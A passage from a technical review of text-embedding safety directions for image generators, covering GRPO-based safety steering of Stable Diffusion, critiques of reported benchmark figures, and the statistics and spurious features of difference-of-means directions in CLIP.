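The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers developed for language models. It judges each output against others for the same prompt. For diffusion models it works as follows:

1. The generator draws several pictures for one prompt, 16 in the main experiments. They start from the same noise and diverge because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step.
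2. HPSv2 encodes each picture, and the formula above gives its reward $r_k$.
3. The method converts the rewards into advantages, $A_k = (r_k - \bar r)/(\sigma + \delta)$, where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny constant.
4. An update makes the denoising steps behind pictures with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far each update can go, and a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

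Because of the third step, the denominator $\lVert t + av \rVert$ has almost no effect on training. Any offset that all the images share also cancels, including the one from the modality gap.

The table shows an invented group of four pictures for an explicit prompt. The fourth column is the match plus half the safety score.

| Picture | Match with prompt | Safety score | Steered total | Advantage without steering | Advantage with steering |
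|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure | 0.30 | -0.10 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Partly clothed | 0.28 | -0.04 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Clothed | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Empty room | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.19 | -1.67 | -1.64 |

Steering moves the clothed figure to the top. The empty room has the highest safety score but comes last because it doesn't match the prompt. The nude figure keeps a small positive advantage because the empty room lowers the group's average, so this group alone would make nudity slightly more likely. The clothed figure's likelihood would rise much more, and later groups would contain more pictures like it.

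Kumar and colleagues trained small added matrices with about 2.4 million parameters, under 0.3% of the model. They used about 1,900 prompts describing nudity, written with the chatbot Grok, and over 7,100 ordinary prompts about the number, position and colour of objects. A full run took about 72 GPU-hours. The method's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require safe and unsafe example images or a newly trained classifier.

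### Two variants behind the headline figures

Kumar and colleagues report results for two versions of the direction, one that uses both sets of anchors and one, called "Unsafe Anchor", that drops the safe phrases. In a figure caption, they describe what appears to be the same variant as using an "empty prompt" (a full stop), presumably in place of the safe phrases.

They tested both on the I2P prompts, using NudeNet to count exposed body parts and Q16 to classify images as inappropriate or not. They also measured FID on ordinary COCO captions. Lower scores are better in every column.

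| Version | Body parts found by NudeNet | Inappropriate according to Q16 | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% | 37.4 |
| Both anchor sets | 31 | 18.07% | 52.3 |
| Unsafe anchors only | 15 | 33.43% | 48.5 |

The paper's abstract claims 15 nudity detections and 18.07% inappropriate content, as if one model had achieved both. The 15 detections came from the variant with unsafe anchors only, and the 18.07% came from the variant with both sets of anchors. The first variant produces inappropriate images almost twice as often as the abstract suggests.

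The difference between 31 and 15 detections also matters less than it looks, because NudeNet counts feet, bellies and armpits too. These make up 27 of the 31 detections with both anchor sets and 12 of the 15 with unsafe anchors only. That leaves four detections of breasts, genitals or buttocks with both anchor sets and three with unsafe anchors only, compared with 304 for the original model. Both variants almost eliminated explicit nudity on these prompts, and the variant with both anchor sets was much better at everything else.

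"Everything else" covers seven categories of harm. With both anchor sets, the rate for violence fell from 46.3% to 17.3% and for self-harm from 47.9% to 15.9%, although the unsafe training prompts were all about nudity. With unsafe anchors only, the rate for harassment was 39.6%, compared with 37.5% for the original model, and the rate for illegal activity was 40.4%, compared with 40.0%. Kumar and colleagues describe the improvement outside nudity as generalization. A simpler explanation for much of it may be that two of the safe phrases mention violence, gore or weapons.

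Q16 is itself based on CLIP embeddings, as Carvajal Reyes and colleagues note, so NudeNet's result is stronger evidence than the Q16 figures. The Q16 ranking against rival methods is also uncertain, because the paper's comparison gives the closest competitor, Safe-DPO, an overall rate of 19.8% but a higher rate in every individual category it lists.

### The effect on ordinary pictures

Kumar and colleagues used GenEval to check whether the model could still follow ordinary prompts. The benchmark tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position.

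| GenEval task | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Trained on nudity prompts only | Trained on nudity and compositional prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.8% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Two objects | 39.7% | 43.9% | 61.4% |
| Counting | 31.6% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Colours | 74.7% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| Position | 3.0% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Colour of each object | 5.8% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Overall | 42.1% | 44.1% | 47.8% |

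The rise to 47.8% is a real improvement on the benchmark, but safety steering probably didn't cause it. The 7,100 ordinary training prompts came from a collection modelled on GenEval, and their reward, at least under Equation 5, was HPSv2's unmodified similarity. Most of the gain came from pictures with two objects, which training on such prompts should improve. Training on nudity prompts alone is a better test of the safety method. It raised the score by two points, a small difference on 553 prompts, and showed no sign of damage.

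FID, however, worsened from 37.4 to 52.3 with both anchor sets, while several rival methods stayed below 41. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs, and argue that FID is a poor measure of how good a picture looks. Both points are reasonable. A preference reward can also push every picture towards the style people tend to choose. If their program followed the printed algorithm, the bonus for "safe" content on harmless prompts would be a further cause. The reported experiments can't separate these explanations.

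### Other rewards and longer anchor lists

A comparison of reward designs is the best evidence for the steered target. The "mean unsafe score" is NudeNet's average score on nudity prompts. The FID values can't be compared with the ones above because the same original model has a different FID here (90.9).

| Reward | Ordinary prompts | Nudity prompts | Mean unsafe score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
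| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | – | 0.99 | 90.9 |
| CLIP match, rewarded for ordinary prompts and penalised for nudity prompts | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.246 | 99.6 |
| The same, plus a penalty from a chat model | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.151 | 103.4 |
| CLIP match penalised, nudity prompts only | none | 1,500 | 0.018 | 167.5 |
| Steered target | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.002 | 98.5 |

The steered target and the reward in the second row used the same number of prompts of each kind and ended with almost the same FID, but the steered target left far less nudity. A penalty for matching an explicit prompt only pushes the generator away from that prompt, whereas the steered target still rewards images that show the rest of what the prompt describes.

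The purely negative reward is an extreme example of the weakness of penalties. It is highest for the picture least like the prompt, even if that picture shows nothing recognisable. The model collapsed, producing blurred images with unnatural colours and no recognisable structure. They contained little nudity, but the similarity between pictures and prompts also fell, from 27.1 to 23.3. This run included no ordinary prompts, which may have contributed to the collapse.

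When Kumar and colleagues used a larger, more varied set of anchors written by ChatGPT, the GenEval score fell to 10.8, about a quarter of the original model's. They attribute the drop to "hard anchor constraints" but don't test this. The longer safe list includes phrases about landscapes, food and cute animals, so the direction may have pulled pictures towards those subjects.

The details of this run are uncertain because an appendix lists the longer set of safe phrases under another experiment, "Safety Prompt Scaling", which added a dataset of over 30,000 safety prompts. That model did well, with a GenEval score of 48.8 and a nudity rate of 0.5%. If both runs used the longer list, the list alone can't have caused the collapse. The result is still a warning that changing the anchors can ruin a generator even when the method stays the same.

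### The plot of safety score against strength

Kumar and colleagues also tested the safety direction on text embeddings. They reworded safe and unsafe prompts with synonyms, bare keywords or negations, and added the direction at increasing strength. A plot shows the safety score $t \cdot v$ rising steadily for both kinds of prompt, with a stable gap between them. They conclude that the direction consistently moves prompts towards safety while keeping safe and unsafe ones distinct.

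The add-and-rescale formula guarantees that the score rises. Scores plotted along a direction built from phrases about trains would show the same upward curves.

A stable gap between scores is no better as evidence. If the plotted embeddings are not rescaled, every score rises by $a$, so the gap stays constant for any direction. If they are rescaled to length one, as in the reward, the gap has to shrink. For example, two prompts with scores of 0.10 and -0.20 would score 0.52 and 0.29 at a strength of 0.5, and 0.74 and 0.63 at a strength of 1. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.22 and then to 0.11.

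The plot is informative at its left edge, where the strength is zero. A gap there means the direction already separates safe from unsafe prompts, even after a change of wording. The rule in Equation 5 relies on this separation. The reward also relies on $x \cdot v$, the safety score of the pictures. Scoring human-labelled safe and unsafe pictures along $v$ and several random directions would test this score directly.

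## How many anchors a direction needs, and on which side

A difference of means needs two sets of anchors, one for the concept and one to compare it with. A safety direction needs unsafe examples as well as safe ones, because the mean of the safe examples is a single point and doesn't show which way texts become safer. Unsafe examples are tempting to leave out because they are unpleasant to collect and hard to cover completely, while safe ones are easy to find. With both sets, the accuracy of the direction depends on how many anchors each contains.

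### Why safe examples alone are not enough

Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the mean embeddings of all safe and all unsafe texts. Suppose we score a text by its cosine similarity to the safe mean, a score known as the safe prototype. The average safe text then beats the average unsafe text by

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \mu_s \rVert^2 - \mu_s \cdot \mu_u}{\lVert \mu_s \rVert} .$$

In the numerator, $\lVert \mu_s \rVert^2$ is the average cosine between two safe texts, and $\mu_s \cdot \mu_u$ is the average cosine between a safe text and an unsafe one. The prototype therefore gives unsafe texts higher scores on average whenever safe texts resemble each other less than they resemble unsafe ones. This can easily happen, because safe texts can be about almost anything, while unsafe texts may cover only a few subjects. In an invented example, the average cosine is 0.65 between safe texts, 0.80 between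 unsafe texts and 0.68 between the two groups. The gap $\Delta$ is then $-0.03/0.81$, or about -0.04.

Kadadekar (2026) proves in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* that no number of safe examples can rule this out. Let $e$ be the unit vector along $\mu_s$ and $a$ the length of $\mu_s$, which is between 0 and 1. The proof describes two worlds with the same safe texts. In both, every unsafe text has the embedding $e$ or $-e$, in proportions that give the mean $b\,e$, so the gap is $a - b$. If $a$ is 0.81, the first world might have $b = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.31, and the second $b = 0.9$ and a gap of -0.09. Someone who has seen only safe texts can't tell which world they are in. The proof only has to show that the safe examples are compatible with either sign of the gap, so it doesn't matter that real unsafe texts don't sit at two opposite points.

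When the direction is the difference of means, the gap between the two averages along it is $\lVert \mu_s - \mu_u \rVert$, which is never negative. In the invented example it is $\sqrt{0.65 + 0.80 - 2 \times 0.68} = 0.3$, so the averages are in the right order, although many individual texts may still be in the wrong order.

### The audit of safe prototypes

Kadadekar also tested the two scores on real chatbot responses from three datasets. People had labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe, and a jury of language models had labelled those in Aegis 2.0. The four frozen encoders were the sentence encoders MiniLM and mpnet, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, whose token states Kadadekar averaged into one vector.

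A prompt alone can help predict whether a response is labelled safe, since dangerous questions attract more unsafe answers. On the full human-labelled collections, prompts alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.83. (AUC is the probability that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one, so 0.5 is chance.) Kadadekar therefore kept only prompts with both safe and unsafe responses in BeaverTails, and only pairs with one of each in PKU-SafeRLHF. All responses to a prompt went into the same split, so no test prompt appeared in training. Aegis had too few such prompts for this filtering and serves as a secondary check.

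The table gives the range of AUCs across the four encoders. Response length and style don't depend on the encoder.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
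| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labelled data, the safe prototype's AUC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545, and that of the difference of means from 0.588 to 0.738. Simple features such as length and punctuation beat the prototype with every encoder. Seven of the prototype's 12 results differed significantly from chance, six of them below it. The sign of $\Delta$ predicted whether the AUC was above or below 0.5 in ten of the 12 cases, and in the other two the gap was almost zero.

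The cosine similarity between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, so the prototype points mostly in the direction the two classes share.

Even the difference of means was a poor filter. Kadadekar set each cut-off to accept about 5% of unsafe responses. At these cut-offs, the difference of means accepted 15% to 26% of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, while the prototype accepted 4% to 6%. On BeaverTails, the difference of means accepted less than 10% of safe responses with every encoder.

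The proof applies to CLIP because it assumes only that embeddings have length one. The AUCs may not carry over, because they were measured on chatbot responses rather than image captions, and none of the four encoders is CLIP.

### How far an unlabelled reference helps

The second set doesn't necessarily need labels. If a share $\pi$ of an unlabelled collection is unsafe, its mean is $\mu_m = (1-\pi)\mu_s + \pi\mu_u$, so

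$$\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi\,(\mu_s - \mu_u) .$$

Subtracting the mean of the whole collection from the safe mean gives the same direction as subtracting the unsafe mean, but the resulting vector is shorter. This assumes that the labelled safe texts and the safe texts in the collection have the same mean.

To test this, Kadadekar took the safe mean from the training data and the reference from responses to other prompts. The small labelled sets in the last row contained 105, 634 and 80 unsafe responses.

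| Reference | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled, 5% unsafe | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| Unlabelled, original mix (57%, 51% and 29% unsafe) | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| Small labelled unsafe set | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

An unlabelled reference helped a good deal when a large share of it was unsafe, but hardly at all when only 5% was. This is because the two safe means differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times the length of $\mu_s - \mu_u$, partly by chance and partly because the samples had different prompts. At 5% unsafe, the useful part of the difference is only 0.05 times that length, so the direction mostly reflects the gap between the safe means.

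The same formula suggests a better use of unlabelled text when unsafe content is rare. One can label the unsafe examples and let the unlabelled collection stand in for the safe side:

$$\mu_m - \mu_u = (1-\pi)\,(\mu_s - \mu_u) .$$

If 5% of the unlabelled texts are unsafe, this keeps 95% of the direction's length instead of 5%. Kadadekar's small labelled sets don't test this directly, because the safe side was labelled too. The unlabelled texts should also resemble the unsafe anchors in form. Otherwise, the direction will partly separate long captions from short phrases, for example.

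### The error from having few anchors

Suppose we draw $M$ concept anchors and $K$ opposite anchors independently from two populations with means $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$. Let $s^2$ be the average squared distance of an anchor from its population's mean, and assume it is the same for both. The error of the first sample mean is

$$\bar p - \mu_p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \mu_p) .$$

When we square this and take the expectation, the products of different anchors' deviations vanish because the draws are independent. That leaves $M$ terms of size $s^2/M^2$, or $s^2/M$ in total. The two sets are also independent of each other, so their errors add:

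$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (\bar p - \bar q) - (\mu_p - \mu_q) \rVert^2 = \frac{s^2}{M} + \frac{s^2}{K} .$$

For vectors of length one, $s^2$ is 1 minus the average cosine between two independent anchors from the same population. In an invented example where the average cosine is 0.7 within each population and 0.655 between them, $s^2$ is 0.3 and the true difference has length $\delta = \sqrt{0.7 + 0.7 - 2 \times 0.655} = 0.3$. With five anchors on one side and three on the other, as in the safety reward of Kumar and colleagues, the expected squared error is $0.3/5 + 0.3/3 = 0.16$, so the typical error is 0.4, which is longer than the true difference.

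In hundreds of dimensions, a random error is usually almost at a right angle to any given direction. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is then about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + s^2/M + s^2/K}} .$$

Some evidence suggests that errors in CLIP spread out in this way. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) used the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to embed 210 unsafe phrases from seven categories. The embeddings had an effective rank of 187, meaning their variation was spread over nearly as many directions as there were phrases.

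| Anchors on each side | Squared error | Length of estimated difference | Cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 and 3 | 0.103 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.060 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 330 and 330 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Most of the error comes from the smaller set. Starting from five anchors on each side, raising the safe side to 100 helps less than raising both sides to ten. For a given total, each side's share of the anchors should be proportional to its $s$, so equal numbers are best if both populations vary equally. With the average cosines of 0.65 and 0.80 from the earlier example, $s$ is 0.59 for safe texts and 0.45 for unsafe ones, so the best ratio is about four safe anchors to three unsafe ones.

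The table also shows that the estimated difference gets shorter as anchors are added, because a small sample's error adds to its length. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models, where more examples reduced the raw difference between the two sides but improved steering. A long difference computed from a few phrases therefore doesn't show that a concept is strong. A fairer estimate of $\delta^2$ adds the two average cosines within the sets, leaving out each anchor's cosine with itself, and subtracts twice the average cosine between the sets.

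We can check an estimate without knowing the true direction by comparing it with a second estimate from fresh anchors. If the errors are independent, the cosine between the two estimates is about the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. In the example, two directions, each estimated from five anchors on one side and three on the other, would have a cosine of about 0.36.

### What larger samples show

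Park and colleagues made the closest measurement for CLIP's text encoder. They drew two sets of phrases from the same category, found the subspace along which each set varied most, and measured how much the two subspaces overlapped. An overlap of 1 means the subspaces coincide.

| Phrases in each set | Unsafe categories | Harmless categories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.342 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.618 |
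| 20 | 0.646 | 0.728 |

Five phrases are clearly too few for a stable estimate of how a category varies, whether or not the category is unsafe. The last row is less certain because Park and colleagues say the two sets had no phrases in common, but two sets of 20 drawn from a category's 30 phrases must share at least ten. They also subtracted each set's mean before computing its subspace, so the overlaps describe variation within a category. A difference of means could be more or less stable.

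For language models, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured the stability of the difference of means itself by comparing vectors from random subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs of examples. On most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These values slightly overstate the stability, because the 500 pairs include each subset. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.90 between the 100-pair and 500-pair vectors corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction. The number of pairs needed may be quite different for CLIP, since it depends on how large $s$ is relative to $\delta$.

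### Matched pairs

Writing anchors in matched pairs can greatly reduce the number needed. Park and colleagues used pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases in their steering method and averaged the differences within each category. This gives the same vector as averaging each side separately and then taking the difference. But when both phrases in a pair describe the same scene, the scene's contribution cancels, so the choice of scenes matters little.

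For $n$ pairs, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_i - q_i \rVert^2 - \delta^2\right) .$$

Suppose the two phrases in a pair have an average cosine of 0.9, while unpaired phrases keep the cosines from the earlier example. The average squared distance within a pair is $2 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, so the error is $(0.2 - 0.09)/n = 0.11/n$, compared with $0.6/n$ without pairing. Five pairs give a cosine of about 0.90 with the true direction. Without pairing, reaching that cosine would take about 27 anchors on each side.

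The pairs still have to cover different scenes. If every pair is set in a kitchen, the average will precisely estimate what "unsafe" means in kitchens but may not apply to other scenes.

### Adding references but not concept examples

Concept activation vectors, which researchers use to study the inside of neural networks, have the same sampling problem. To find the vector for "striped", researchers collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, then either train a linear classifier to separate the two sets or take the difference of their means. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) asked how much the vector changes with a different set of random pictures.

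They proved that the variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random references. For the difference of means, the proof is the calculation above with one side held fixed, and it gives exactly $s^2/N$. For a classifier trained by logistic regression, the proof requires further assumptions and a large $N$. They tested the result with 10 to 300 references on images, tables and texts, and on two hidden layers of CLIP's image encoder.

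The difference of means followed the $1/N$ curve most closely. For logistic regression on CLIP's fourth layer, the fitted curve was $6.72/N + 0.079$. At 300 references the first term is 0.022, so the constant makes up most of the fitted variance. More references may therefore help logistic regression less than the theorem suggests.

$N$ counts only the references. The concept examples stay the same in every run, so any error in their mean doesn't appear in the variance. In the example with five concept anchors, even unlimited references leave an error of $0.3/5 = 0.06$ and a cosine of 0.77 with the true direction. Repeated runs would give almost the same direction each time, but it would be 39 degrees off. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets also made the vector more stable. They point out that a larger set can still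 represent the concept badly.

Adding references makes a direction more stable, but the direction it converges to depends on the collection they come from. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derived the mean and covariance of such vectors and showed that the vectors can depend strongly on which examples represent "not the concept". They used this dependence to attack the method.

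Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP text embeddings to separate unsafe phrases from general harmless ones such as "mountain" and "chair". It caught 94.5% of new unsafe phrases and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of new general ones, but it flagged 27% of harmless phrases about subjects such as combat sports and medical emergencies. Reference phrases closer to the boundary between harmless and unsafe might have produced a more useful direction.

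### Where the cut-off belongs

A direction's sign convention makes zero look like the natural boundary between safe and unsafe, but zero has no special meaning. Let $a$ and $b$ be the means of the safe and unsafe anchors. Along their difference, the point halfway between them has the score

$$\frac{a+b}{2} \cdot \frac{a-b}{\lVert a-b \rVert} = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert a-b \rVert} .$$

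This is zero only if the two means have the same length. An average of fewer vectors tends to be longer, because less of their variation cancels. In the example with average cosines of 0.7 and 0.655, the expected squared length is $0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76$ for the mean of five safe anchors and $0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.80$ for the mean of three unsafe anchors. The estimated difference has length 0.5, so the midpoint is at $-0.04/1.0 = -0.04$.

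Moving the cut-off to -0.04 would not be right either, because that is the midpoint for the anchors. New texts did not contribute to the means, and their average scores are about $(0.7 - 0.655)/0.5 = 0.09$ for safe texts and -0.09 for unsafe ones, so their midpoint is near zero. Scoring the anchors also makes the direction look better than it is, because their safe and unsafe averages are 0.5 apart, while those of new texts are only 0.18 apart.

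A cut-off at zero can be badly wrong for new texts when one group is more varied than the other. In the earlier example, the average cosines were 0.65 for safe texts, 0.80 for unsafe texts and 0.68 between them. With enough anchors to make sampling error negligible, the average score is $(0.65 - 0.68)/0.3 = -0.10$ for safe texts and $(0.68 - 0.80)/0.3 = -0.40$ for unsafe ones. The direction separates the groups correctly, with a midpoint at -0.25, but a cut-off at zero puts the average safe text on the unsafe side. Kumar and colleagues use zero as the boundary in their reward, so the lengths of their two anchor means matter. For images, the average image embedding shifts the scores again. The safest way to set a cut-off is to use a sample of labelled texts or images that were not used to build the direction.

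Decisions based on a cut-off are also less stable than the scores behind them. Wenkmann and Garreau measured the share of inputs for which a concept had a positive effect on a network's output. As they added references, the vector kept getting more stable, but in most settings the variance of this share levelled off. They attribute this to inputs whose effect is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign. In the limit, only inputs with an effect of exactly zero would keep the variance up, but with a few hundred references, near-zero effects are enough. They recommend averaging the share over several independent sets of references.

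### Whether hand-picked phrases count as draws

The formulas assume that anchors are independent draws from a population, but hand-picked phrases rarely are. Nobody has defined the population of safe phrases, and people who write a list tend to repeat their own wording and favourite examples. Asking a language model for the list, as Park and colleagues did, makes it longer but doesn't necessarily make the phrases more independent.

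Suppose the deviations of any two anchors in a set have a correlation of $\rho$ because they share an author's habits. The squared error of the mean of $n$ anchors is then

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big) ,$$

which never falls below $\rho s^2$. With $\rho = 0.3$, fifty anchors are worth $50/15.7$, or about three independent ones. If both sets in the main example have this problem, and their errors are unrelated, fifty anchors on each side give a cosine of about 0.57 with the true direction. Five and three independent anchors did slightly better.

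The list would not look faulty. Shared habits make its phrases more alike, so the average cosine within each set would rise from 0.7 to about 0.79. Comparing the directions computed from two halves of the list wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the same person wrote both halves. Comparing lists that different people wrote independently is more informative, but it still misses errors that everyone makes, and adding more anchors won't remove those errors.

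Choosing anchors deliberately can also beat random sampling. If a population consists of several distinct groups, covering each group in the right proportion removes the error from drawing too many anchors from one and too few from another. This may matter for "unsafe", because unsafe categories vary in largely separate ways. Park and colleagues compared the subspaces of seven unsafe categories, ranging from self-harm to illegal activity, and found an average overlap of 0.028, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds.

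That doesn't prove that each category needs its own direction. Park and colleagues subtracted the categories' means before this comparison, so two categories could still differ from safe texts in the same way. Their linear classifier's high detection rate suggests that the unsafe categories share something that distinguishes them from everyday phrases. But a list of thirty phrases about nudity is poor evidence about self-harm or violence, even if the resulting direction is stable. If there is room for only a few anchors, it makes sense to spread them over the kinds of content the direction has to handle, with a matched safe phrase for each.

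## Spurious features in a direction, and how to find them

A spurious feature is a property that differs between two anchor sets but isn't the concept they are supposed to define. If the safe anchors all describe daytime scenes and the unsafe ones all describe night, the difference of means will point partly from night to day. Adding more anchors of the same kind makes the estimate of this direction more precise but doesn't remove the day-night difference from it.

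The earlier example had a true difference of length 0.3 between the two populations of anchors. Suppose it consists of two parts,

$$\mu_p - \mu_q = 0.24\,c + 0.18\,f ,$$

where $c$ is a unit vector for the concept and $f$ is a unit vector for an unrelated feature, at right angles to $c$. The total length is still 0.3, because $0.24^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.3^2$. Even with unlimited anchors, the direction's cosine with the concept is only $0.24/0.3 = 0.8$, which is an error of 37 degrees. With fewer anchors, sampling error makes it worse:

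| Anchors on each side | Cosine with the difference between the populations | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 330 and 330 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If two people each drew 50 anchors per side from these populations, their directions would have a cosine of about 0.88 with each other but only 0.75 with the concept, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

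A word with two senses can cause a similar error, but it is easier to fix. If CLIP encodes one of a set's five anchors in the wrong sense, a fifth of the set's mean comes from the wrong subject, and rewording that anchor fixes this. If every anchor contains the ambiguous word, the second sense enters the direction like any other spurious feature.

A real correlation in the world is harder to classify, because whether it is an error depends on the use. Photos of lifeguards usually show water, so it is reasonable for CLIP to place "a lifeguard" close to pictures of beaches. This association comes from the training data, so it would remain even if the anchors were perfectly matched, and other encoders trained on similar data would probably share it. It is helpful for sorting holiday photos but misleading when a photo shows a lifeguard waiting for a bus. A spurious feature of the anchors doesn't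 need any such basis in the world. For example, one set of phrases may be longer than the other, a difference that has no counterpart in pictures.

### Failures found in CLIP's scores

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for unexpected features behind CLIP's scores for the classes of ImageNet. Their method works as follows:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on states from the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. It has 30,000 components, of which 64 are active for any image.
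2. For an image and a class name with cosine $y$, they estimate the contribution of each component as $R_j = a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$, where $a_j$ is the component's activation. This is roughly how much the cosine would fall without the component.
3. They compute the mean and standard deviation of each contribution over about 200 images that belong to the class.
4. They then look at images outside the class that still score high for its name. If a component contributes more than three standard deviations above its mean, they flag it and inspect the images by eye.

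For instance, a component for machinery would contribute far more to the score for "crane" on photos of building sites than on photos of the bird. The estimates in the second step seem sound, since deleting the components they ranked highest lowered the cosine faster than deleting random ones.

The search found over 220 failures of four kinds in CLIP ViT-B/16. Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether better prompts would help. They measured the AUC for separating real class members from the misleading images, first with a short class name and then with templates, a fuller class name, or both. The table shows the change in AUC.

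| Kind of failure | Cases | Templates | Fuller class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several senses | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | -0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text visible in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Visual correlations | 57 | -0.002 | -0.001 | -0.005 |

The standard errors were about 0.01 for visual correlations and 0.02 to 0.04 for the rest. Better wording therefore helps when the wording causes the problem, and it seems to reduce the effect of visible text, but it doesn't reduce the effect of visual correlations. If a direction responds to an object's usual surroundings, describing the object more carefully probably won't fix it.

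Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings. These performed better than class names on ambiguity and visible text, but worse on visual correlations. The advantage on ambiguity is expected, because the classifiers learned from labelled pictures rather than from words. The search also favoured the classifiers by selecting images on which the class names failed. But the visual test favoured the class names, because it included 50 artifacts already known from ImageNet, the classifiers' training dataset. The comparison suggests that a text direction avoids some quirks of a particular image collection, but the size of the advantage depends on the choice of test cases.

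An image-trained direction can rely heavily on such a quirk. Dreyer and colleagues took a version of CLIP made for skin lesions and trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma. Two of its most influential components responded to a red or pink tint, and the classifier had learned to associate redness with harmless lesions. When the researchers increased the red in the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

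### Backgrounds

The standard test for background correlations is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Most of the training images show a bird in its usual habitat, while the test images pair birds and backgrounds evenly. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

When Zaazou and Thomas had a CLIP ViT-B/16 choose between the class names "landbird" and "waterbird", it was right for 74.5% of the images overall but only 51.3% in the worst group. The direction from one name to the other evidently separates backgrounds as well as birds. The word "water" may be partly responsible, but it can't be the only cause of such errors, because SigLIP 2 reached only 36.3% in the worst group on natural photos of bramblings and bulbuls, whose names don't mention a habitat. Some of those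 mistakes may just be due to the two species being hard to tell apart.

A linear classifier trained on the frozen CLIP embeddings reached 61.6% accuracy in the worst group when 95% of its training birds were in their usual habitat, but only 24.5% when all of them were. A few birds outside their usual habitat were enough for the image-trained direction to beat the text direction, but it did much worse without any.

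The additivity of CLIP's embeddings helps to explain these results. If an image embedding is roughly a sum of a foreground part $x_{\text{fg}}$ and a background part $x_{\text{bg}}$, its score along a direction $d$ is

$$x \cdot d \approx x_{\text{fg}} \cdot d + x_{\text{bg}} \cdot d .$$

The background changes the score unless $d$ is orthogonal to the directions in which backgrounds vary. Zaazou and Thomas reduced this effect by pasting each object onto $K$ random backgrounds and averaging the embeddings. The remaining background variance fell as $1/K$, and as $K$ grew, the average became more similar to the object's name and less similar to the names of backgrounds. The same technique could help when building a direction from image anchors. If both anchor sets appear on the same backgrounds, the average background cancels in the difference of means.

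Zaazou and Thomas retrained the image encoder so that an object on any background produces its averaged embedding. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.3% to 72.1% when classifying with class names, and from 24.5% to 91.8% with a linear classifier trained only on birds in their usual habitat. As a control, they trained another encoder on the same composite images with ordinary class labels, and the linear classifier test gave 71.4%. Most of the linear classifier's improvement thus came from training the encoder on varied backgrounds, but the averaged targets added another 20 points.

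The retrained encoder is worse at recognising backgrounds, which is a serious drawback if a score must also work for places. The method also needs cut-out objects, although 50 were nearly enough. It can't separate features that are part of the object itself, such as the glasses on a face.

### Checking the anchors

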